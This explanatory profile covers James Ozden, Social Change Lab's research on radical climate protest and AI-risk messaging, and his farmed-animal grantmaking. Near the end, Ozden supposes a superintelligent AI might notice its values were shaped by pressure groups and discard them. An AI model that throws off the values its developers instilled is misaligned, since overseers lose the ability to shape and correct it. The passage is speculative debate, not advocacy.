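The UN climate summit COP27 opened the day before the blockade began and ran until 18 November, so people were also hearing about the climate from other sources. Social Change Lab thought the summit probably explained why support for climate policies rose over the same fortnight. It argued that the summit could not explain the radical flank effect, because people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil warmed to Friends of the Earth but not to climate policies. The argument is reasonable but does not rule out every alternative. Someone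 who followed the news closely that week might have come across both groups, and the survey asked about the two groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them.

The lab found signs of polarisation over climate policies. Among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less, while among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more tended to support them more. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people by their overall awareness of Just Stop Oil, but when they looked at how each person had changed over the fortnight, it was weak enough to be due to chance. The survey therefore cannot show whether the protest polarised people's views or whether those views already differed before it.

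The lab had polled on Just Stop Oil that April and found no sign that support for climate policies had been harmed. It suggested that the earlier campaign had been better received because it blocked oil depots and disrupted ordinary people less.

The study later appeared in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). Ozden is one of its four authors, along with Brent Simpson, who had led the earlier experiments. The four suggest that moderate climate groups could use the effect more deliberately.

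Later studies give moderate groups reason to be careful. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment that tested how a representative sample of 8,001 French people reacted to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies. Support for a more moderate group did not rise. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a milder result from two smaller experiments by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK. The researchers found that disruptive tactics could turn people against the activists, but found no evidence that the tactics reduced support for the wider movement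 or for climate action.

A German study of press coverage, *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, describes the research as mixed and notes that conflicting results often come from different methods. Experiments can isolate a protest's effect, but participants usually respond to a short description of one. The lab followed a real campaign that almost everyone had heard of, but could not control who noticed it or what else they saw that week. Its study is decent evidence that one British campaign helped a moderate charity a little, but much weaker evidence that disruption usually helps.

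### Handover

The lab outlasted its first grant, but its funding remained short-term. Social Change Lab's *Director of Research* (2022), a job advert from that autumn, offered a six-month contract, with any extension dependent on funding. In May 2023 Ozden and a colleague, Cathy Rogers, argued in a guide for philanthropists that most donations go to large nonprofits such as Greenpeace, although smaller activist groups are better at drawing attention to an issue.

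Ozden stepped down in September 2023, a little under two years after founding the lab, and became an adviser. His successor was Mabli Jones, previously deputy director of the refugee charity Asylum Matters, according to InfluenceWatch's *Social Change Lab*, a profile on a website critical of left-wing nonprofits. The lab then had four staff. In a March 2024 job advertisement, *Director (Maternity Cover)*, the lab sought a director for 12 months. By late 2025 the director was Sam Nadel, a former head of policy and advocacy at Oxfam. Nadel reported that the lab had raised about $240,000 over the previous year, and described Ozden as its "founder and adviser".

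### Research on AI

Under Ozden, the lab mentioned existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) only as a possible future topic. His successors began studying public campaigning on AI in 2025. In a report that year, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the lab called most AI safety advocacy "insider-focused", slow and cut off from the public.

In June 2025 the lab set out five things a movement needs in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence: a shared grievance, an event that triggers wider anger, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. The lab thought AI campaigners were short of most of these. People enjoyed using chatbots more than they feared them, and there had been no AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl. When Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, warned about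 the end of humanity, news coverage soon faded. Hollywood writers and Google employees had protested about particular uses of AI, but their campaigns had not united. The article illustrates the five conditions with well-known movements such as civil rights and climate but does not check whether failed movements lacked them, so the list is more useful as questions for organisers than for predicting success.

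The lab then turned to which arguments would persuade people to act. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Nadel (2025) asked donors for $52,747 to test messages on about 1,600 people, study earlier movements against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and interview 20 to 30 campaigners and funders. The appeal had raised no money with 15 days left.

By March 2026 the lab had nevertheless run a larger experiment, testing 11 arguments about the harms of AI on 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the forum LessWrong, gives some of the scores. On an index of willingness to act, which rates the arguments relative to one another, environmental damage scored highest at 100, while job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real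 petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

Other research supports the low score for extinction but not the modest one for jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They also found that extinction did worst, in every demographic group, but that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The lab's trial had no argument about children and AI companions, so the two studies did not test the same set of arguments.

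The AI issue that most alarms people may not be the one that gets them to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a London protest in early 2026, mentions a separate finding by the lab that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. People mention job losses most often without prompting, but environmental arguments did more to make them willing to act.

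In *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026), the lab drew a practical lesson from the trial, which was that data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, give local campaigners something definite to oppose because they need land, water and planning permission. By July 2026, more than 500 organisations from 47 American states had joined a coalition against data centres. The trial fits this account but did not test it, since reading an argument about the environment is very different from learning that someone plans to build a data centre nearby.

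The article also urges foundations to fund these campaigns early, and cites the Climate Emergency Fund, which had put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. Nadel lists the same fund among the lab's donors.

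## Grantmaking for farmed animals and later views on protest and AI

As a grantmaker at Mobius, Ozden chose which organisations to fund with money from Ari Nessel, a property entrepreneur, and followed up on the results. Nessel is the sole principal of Mobius and has helped to direct over $40 million in donations through it and related ventures, according to *Ari Nessel*, a profile by Mighty Earth, an environmental group on whose board he sits. When Ozden advertised for his successor in 2026, he described Mobius as one of the world's ten largest funders of farmed animal welfare work.

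The job also involved starting organisations and looking for gaps in the movement. Perussi, who coordinates these projects at Mobius, says it helps to incubate groups including Farmed Animal Funders, Food Solutions Action and The Pollination Project. Nessel, who owns Mobius, founded or co-founded all three.

Ozden and Perussi also wrote the spring 2026 call for applications to the Strategic Animal Funding Circle, a group of donors who invite proposals together. The 2025 call, *Strategic Animal Funding Circle Round 2 is now live*, listed legal advocacy and insect welfare research, and ruled out sanctuaries, individual diet change and help for farmers leaving the industry. Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a grants listing, puts a typical grant at about $50,000 and each round at about $500,000. The circle prefers young organisations with budgets under $200,000. In 2021, Ozden had asked effective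 altruists to fund protest groups at a similar stage.

He also co-hosts How I Learned to Love Shrimp, a podcast about ways to help animals. Some guests are other funders. The episode *Jesse Marks on becoming a major grant maker* features Marks, who runs farm animal grants at The Navigation Fund, which Ozden considers the movement's second-largest funder.

In May 2026 Ozden moved to Coefficient Giving, where he makes farm animal welfare grants.

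### Why he puts farmed animals before climate

Ozden still thinks climate change is a serious and worsening problem, but in his interview with Changed My Mind, shared on How I Learned to Love Shrimp, he said society is at least moving in the right direction. Almost every country has some commitment to cut emissions, and major banks and businesses accept that the problem exists. Factory farming, by contrast, is the normal way to produce meat. He guessed that it accounts for 90 per cent of farmed animals in the UK and more worldwide, and said almost no company or government accepts the need to change it. Only a few thousand people work on the problem, so he thinks each one matters a great deal.

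Aidan, one of the podcast's two hosts, suggested that the same facts could support choosing climate instead, because it has momentum and extra effort might bring real change now, while animal welfare may still be too far from mainstream politics. Ozden replied that so many talented people already work on climate that he would add little, and that he might just be stubborn and like difficult problems.

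That explains why one more person matters less in a crowded field, but it doesn't show that anyone can achieve much in a field that faces this much resistance. Ozden had spent two years at Animal Rebellion without a breakthrough. His better evidence comes from campaigns targeting companies. In a forum comment, he wrote that seven major UK retailers had committed to giving their meat chickens 20 per cent more space, which by the estimates he cited would improve the lives of 500 million birds a year. If the retailers follow through, a small field will have improved the lives of many animals without first persuading the public.

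### How much money the field can use

In a forum discussion before his move, Ozden defended giving much more money to farmed animal work. The question had become practical because staff at the AI company Anthropic were deciding where to donate. Lewis Bollard, who manages Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare fund, later reported in *The AI Windfall* (2026) that people newly rich from AI had given tens of millions of dollars that year to help factory-farmed animals.

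A commenter named Abraham worried that new donors would send all their money through a few funds with similar views. He also doubted that farmed animal groups could use the money well. In his view, most of the value of welfare work comes from the first $20 million to $40 million spent on it. He argued that campaigns to change people's diets mostly fail, and that where they succeed they risk increasing chicken farming. He favoured a smaller, better coordinated movement.

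Ozden answered that farmed animal work receives only about $250 million a year, compared with $10 billion for climate mitigation and $11 billion for global development. He found it hard to believe that such a small field was already running out of good projects. Abraham thought the comparison was misleading, because much of the money in those larger fields goes to ineffective work. Ozden then pointed to GiveWell, which recommends unusually cost-effective global health charities and had directed over $400 million in a year.

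He also listed specific uses for the money:

- Many important countries have fewer than five full-time staff on corporate campaigns, which he thinks work relatively well.
- Only 2,000 to 3,000 people worldwide work full-time on farm animal welfare, often for less than other nonprofits pay.
- New companies or prizes could produce better stunning equipment and ways to monitor welfare on farms.
- The movement has spent little on political work, while its opponents pay to delay or overturn reforms.

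This list is more persuasive than the comparison with other causes, because a large country with almost no campaigners is a gap that a grant could fill, while climate groups' spending doesn't show whether another animal campaign would work. Abraham still doubted that expanding most of this work would help many more animals. He was keen on welfare technology but thought its best projects could already find funders. He gave no calculation for his threshold of $20 million to $40 million, and Ozden gave none for his expectation that further grants would help several animals per dollar.

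*The $120 Million Question* supports Ozden's side. It estimates that the field's four largest funds could absorb about $120 million in new money in a year, with roughly half or more going to expand existing work. But those funds, including Coefficient Giving's, would receive the money.

Ozden agreed with Abraham that donors should try more decentralised ways of giving. Before its collapse, FTX had let individuals hand out some of its charitable money, and Ozden had almost received one of those grants. He guessed that the method also wasted a lot. In another comment he complained that more people were "functionally cosplaying being interested in EA" to win funding, and said he disliked having to question their motives.

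### When he thinks protest works

Ozden now thinks protest works under certain conditions, whereas in his activist years he believed that more protest always brought more results. Enough people must care deeply about the issue, feel frustrated that others are ignoring it and be willing to risk arrest. The protest should also follow a lull. Success also depends on how much attention the issue already gets and whether politicians or journalists will champion it from the inside. Social Change Lab's early research also found that large and nonviolent protests tend to do better.

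By these standards, Britain has become a poor place for more disruptive protest. Ozden thinks several years of continuous protest have exhausted the patience of the public and the courts, so activists face longer sentences and more hatred. He believes movements need quiet periods between intense ones.

The conditions describe Extinction Rebellion in 2018 well, but Ozden was there and had its success in mind, so the fit doesn't test them. They are also hard to apply in advance. He told a forum reader that Extinction Rebellion's founders had run very similar campaigns a year earlier without much success, and that luck, timing and personal connections matter too. He did not think the eventual success was a fluke, because the founders had a good plan and kept trying until the time was right.

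Ozden has become more worried about polarisation, which the lab had seen signs of around Just Stop Oil. Mark and Paul Engler, who write about social movements, argue that polarisation can be productive because it forces people to take a side. Ozden sees some sense in this, but fears that a cause tied to one party will end in gridlock, or in laws that the next government reverses. His example was American climate policy under Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

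The hosts also asked about backlash. Britain has passed new laws against disruptive protest, including an offence of "locking on", or attaching oneself to something to cause an obstruction. Ozden still considers Extinction Rebellion's effect very positive. He is less sure about Just Stop Oil, which he links to more repressive laws but also to the Labour government's decision to stop licensing new oil and gas fields, the group's main demand. He does not know how to weigh a gain for the climate against a loss for democracy. He thinks five-year prison sentences for nonviolent protesters are too harsh.

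After Ozden left the conversation, the hosts raised two objections. Thom, a former lawyer, said that people who can vote should not break the law to get their way, even peacefully. He would condemn his political opponents for doing so, and thought he should hold his own side to the same rule. Aidan was more concerned about the people whose day a protest disrupts than about legality. He argued that each person's loss may be small, but the losses add up and are harder to justify when no one knows whether the protest achieves anything.

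Thom's argument is weaker for farmed animals than for most causes, since animals cannot vote or campaign for themselves. Aidan's objection is harder for Ozden to answer, because if protest works only under some conditions, organisers need a reason to think those conditions hold before they ask strangers to make sacrifices.

### The case for winnable campaigns

On 1 November 2024, Ozden published *Winning is underrated in grassroots movements*, an essay on choosing goals. It drew on a Social Change Lab survey of more than 100 political scientists and sociologists, who ranked achievable demands second among the strategic and tactical factors that help a movement succeed. Ozden argued that activists who never see progress lose heart and leave, taking their experience with them, and that victories attract recruits. A campaign with an end date also gives people a chance to rest.

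This was a change from his years in groups that demanded net zero or a plant-based food system by 2025. He accepted that Extinction Rebellion and Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against economic inequality, had changed public debate without achievable demands. But he thought such groups struggle to last, and that a movement may need broad demands early and narrower ones later.

One of his model campaigns was a pair of ballot measures in Denver that would have banned slaughterhouses and the sale of fur. Voters rejected both four days after he published the essay. When he reposted it in March 2025, he added that perhaps "they weren't winnable enough after all". The Denver vote shows how hard it is to identify winnable goals beforehand. A commenter, citing the journalist Matthew Yglesias, raised the opposite danger that groups that need victories to keep supporters and donors happy may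 pursue ones that hardly matter.

### How activists use evidence

While running Social Change Lab, Ozden presented polling to the groups whose protests it had studied. Activists thanked him for good results and wanted to show them to journalists and funders, but when the results suggested little effect, or even harm, they said that the study was flawed or had measured the wrong thing. He understood why, since people who have risked prison for a tactic find it painful to hear that it may be making things worse. But the lab's later work was about which tactics succeed, and he wondered what the research was for if groups would not change their tactics in response.

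Aidan also concluded, and Ozden accepted, that even if disruptive protest works in general, a group that ignores evidence about its own tactics may not deserve support.

Ozden's account is from memory, and he does not name the studies that activists dismissed. The lab's surveys had limits, so some of the complaints may have been fair. His criticism still holds if activists raised such doubts only about results they disliked.

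In March 2025 he extended the argument to history in *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements* (Ozden, 2025), observing that groups with very different strategies all claim support from the past. Advocates of disruption cite the Freedom Riders of the American civil rights movement, while advocates of lobbying cite the insiders who helped to pass the Civil Rights Acts. Others point to the contraceptive pill as proof that technology drives change, or to the citizens' assembly that preceded Ireland's lifting of its abortion ban. These groups seldom mention cases in which their preferred method failed. Ozden had done something similar himself in 2021, when he offered the AIDS campaign group Act Up! as an example of how much protest can achieve. The 2025 essay lists it among the cases that advocates of disruption select.

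He recommended asking how credible a study would seem if it supported the other side. Researchers can also protect themselves by deciding which evidence will count and how they will analyse it before they see any results. He had stopped calling himself "radical" so that he could consider compromise and gradual progress.

The commenter D0TheMath thought the essay was too humble, because others can learn from why successful movements succeeded. D0TheMath argued that civil rights protesters broke unjust laws and the violence they met exposed the injustice of those laws, whereas throwing soup at a painting does neither. Ozden replied that forthcoming research from the lab had found no large penalty for protests whose connection to their cause was hard to see. He said disruptiveness seemed to matter more, though the analysis was unfinished. His reply answers the claim that illogical protests backfire,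 but not D0TheMath's main point about why some protests succeed.

Ozden still values research. He told the podcast that he now prefers to show a group its options, such as targeting elites or targeting the public, with the historical evidence for each, and let the group decide.

### A disagreement with his old group

While at Mobius, Ozden criticised a campaign by Animal Rising (formerly Animal Rebellion) to stop new factory farms from getting planning permission. He was replying to an article by one of its campaigners, who had accused sceptics of offering no alternative except "surrender". He found this accusation insulting to the groups that had won better conditions for hundreds of millions of birds.

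His main worry was that the campaign might undo some of those gains. If every chicken gets 20 per cent more space, a shed holds about a sixth fewer birds, and some producers want to build more sheds to make up the difference. Blocking the new sheds could delay the reform or encourage companies to buy abroad. Ozden cited a report that 95 per cent of Britain's current or potential trade partners have lower animal welfare standards.

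The two sides also disagreed about how many animals a blocked farm spares. The campaigner said the farms raised an average of a million birds a year and might have operated for 30 years, which would come to 30 million birds each. Ozden thought other producers would fill the gap much sooner, and mentioned an estimate, made with the animal group Anima, that the effect lasts about a year. That would reduce the figure to a million birds per farm, although the estimate's author called it highly uncertain. Ozden noted that UK chicken imports had almost doubled between 2012 and 2022. This shows that foreign supply can grow, but a ten-year trend is weak evidence of how fast it would replace a particular farm.

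The campaigner expected import restrictions to follow. Ozden replied that Britain still imports fur 25 years after banning fur farming. He believed factory farming could end, but not within a few years. In this exchange he estimated that it would take 20 to 50 years, and in another comment about 75.

He asked Animal Rising what evidence would change its mind, and gave examples of what would change his:

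- At least 80 per cent of the blocked farms are not ones planning to give birds more space.
- At least 80 per cent of the extra imports come from countries with high welfare standards.
- The government commits to banning imports below UK minimum standards within five years.
- The campaign raises prices by about 5 per cent, or producers take three years to replace the lost supply.

He did not say how many of these he would need. But most are measurable, and stating them in advance made it harder to explain away an unwelcome answer.

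### Statements on AI

Little of Ozden's own writing is about AI. In his 2021 post, he mentioned it only in passing, as a cause that a new movement organisation might help.

He wrote at more length in spring 2026, in a comment on Michael Dickens's forum post *The future will be weirder than that*. Dickens criticised animal advocates who expect transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, to speed up inventions such as cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, but leave politics much as it is. Ozden agreed that advocates probably underrate how strange the future could become, but was not convinced that this should shift much money or effort.

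He reasoned that if the future is that strange, with AI companies replacing governments and an AI deciding the rules on cultivated meat, for example, advocates can do little now to shape it. People are already trying to give AI systems values that favour animals, but a superintelligent system might realise that pressure groups had influenced its values and discard them, or work out unaided that factory farming is cruel and inefficient. He therefore thought advocates would make most of their difference in futures where change is slower and less strange. He still supported researching the question, building the capacity to respond quickly, and trying to influence AI companies, though he doubted that research could produce much usable advice.

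Dickens replied that an AI whose values had been changed would judge the change by its new values, and so would have no reason to reverse it. That is a good answer to Ozden's example of the pressure groups, but it doesn't answer his broader argument about unpredictability, in which Dickens himself saw some merit. Dickens said that even if AI were 90 per cent likely to care about animals by default, raising the chance to 91 per cent could still be worth the cost. He also tentatively suggested that campaigning for a pause in AI development might be the best thing animal advocates could do.

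Ozden has no known public statement on pausing AI or on protests about AI, so his position on both is unknown.
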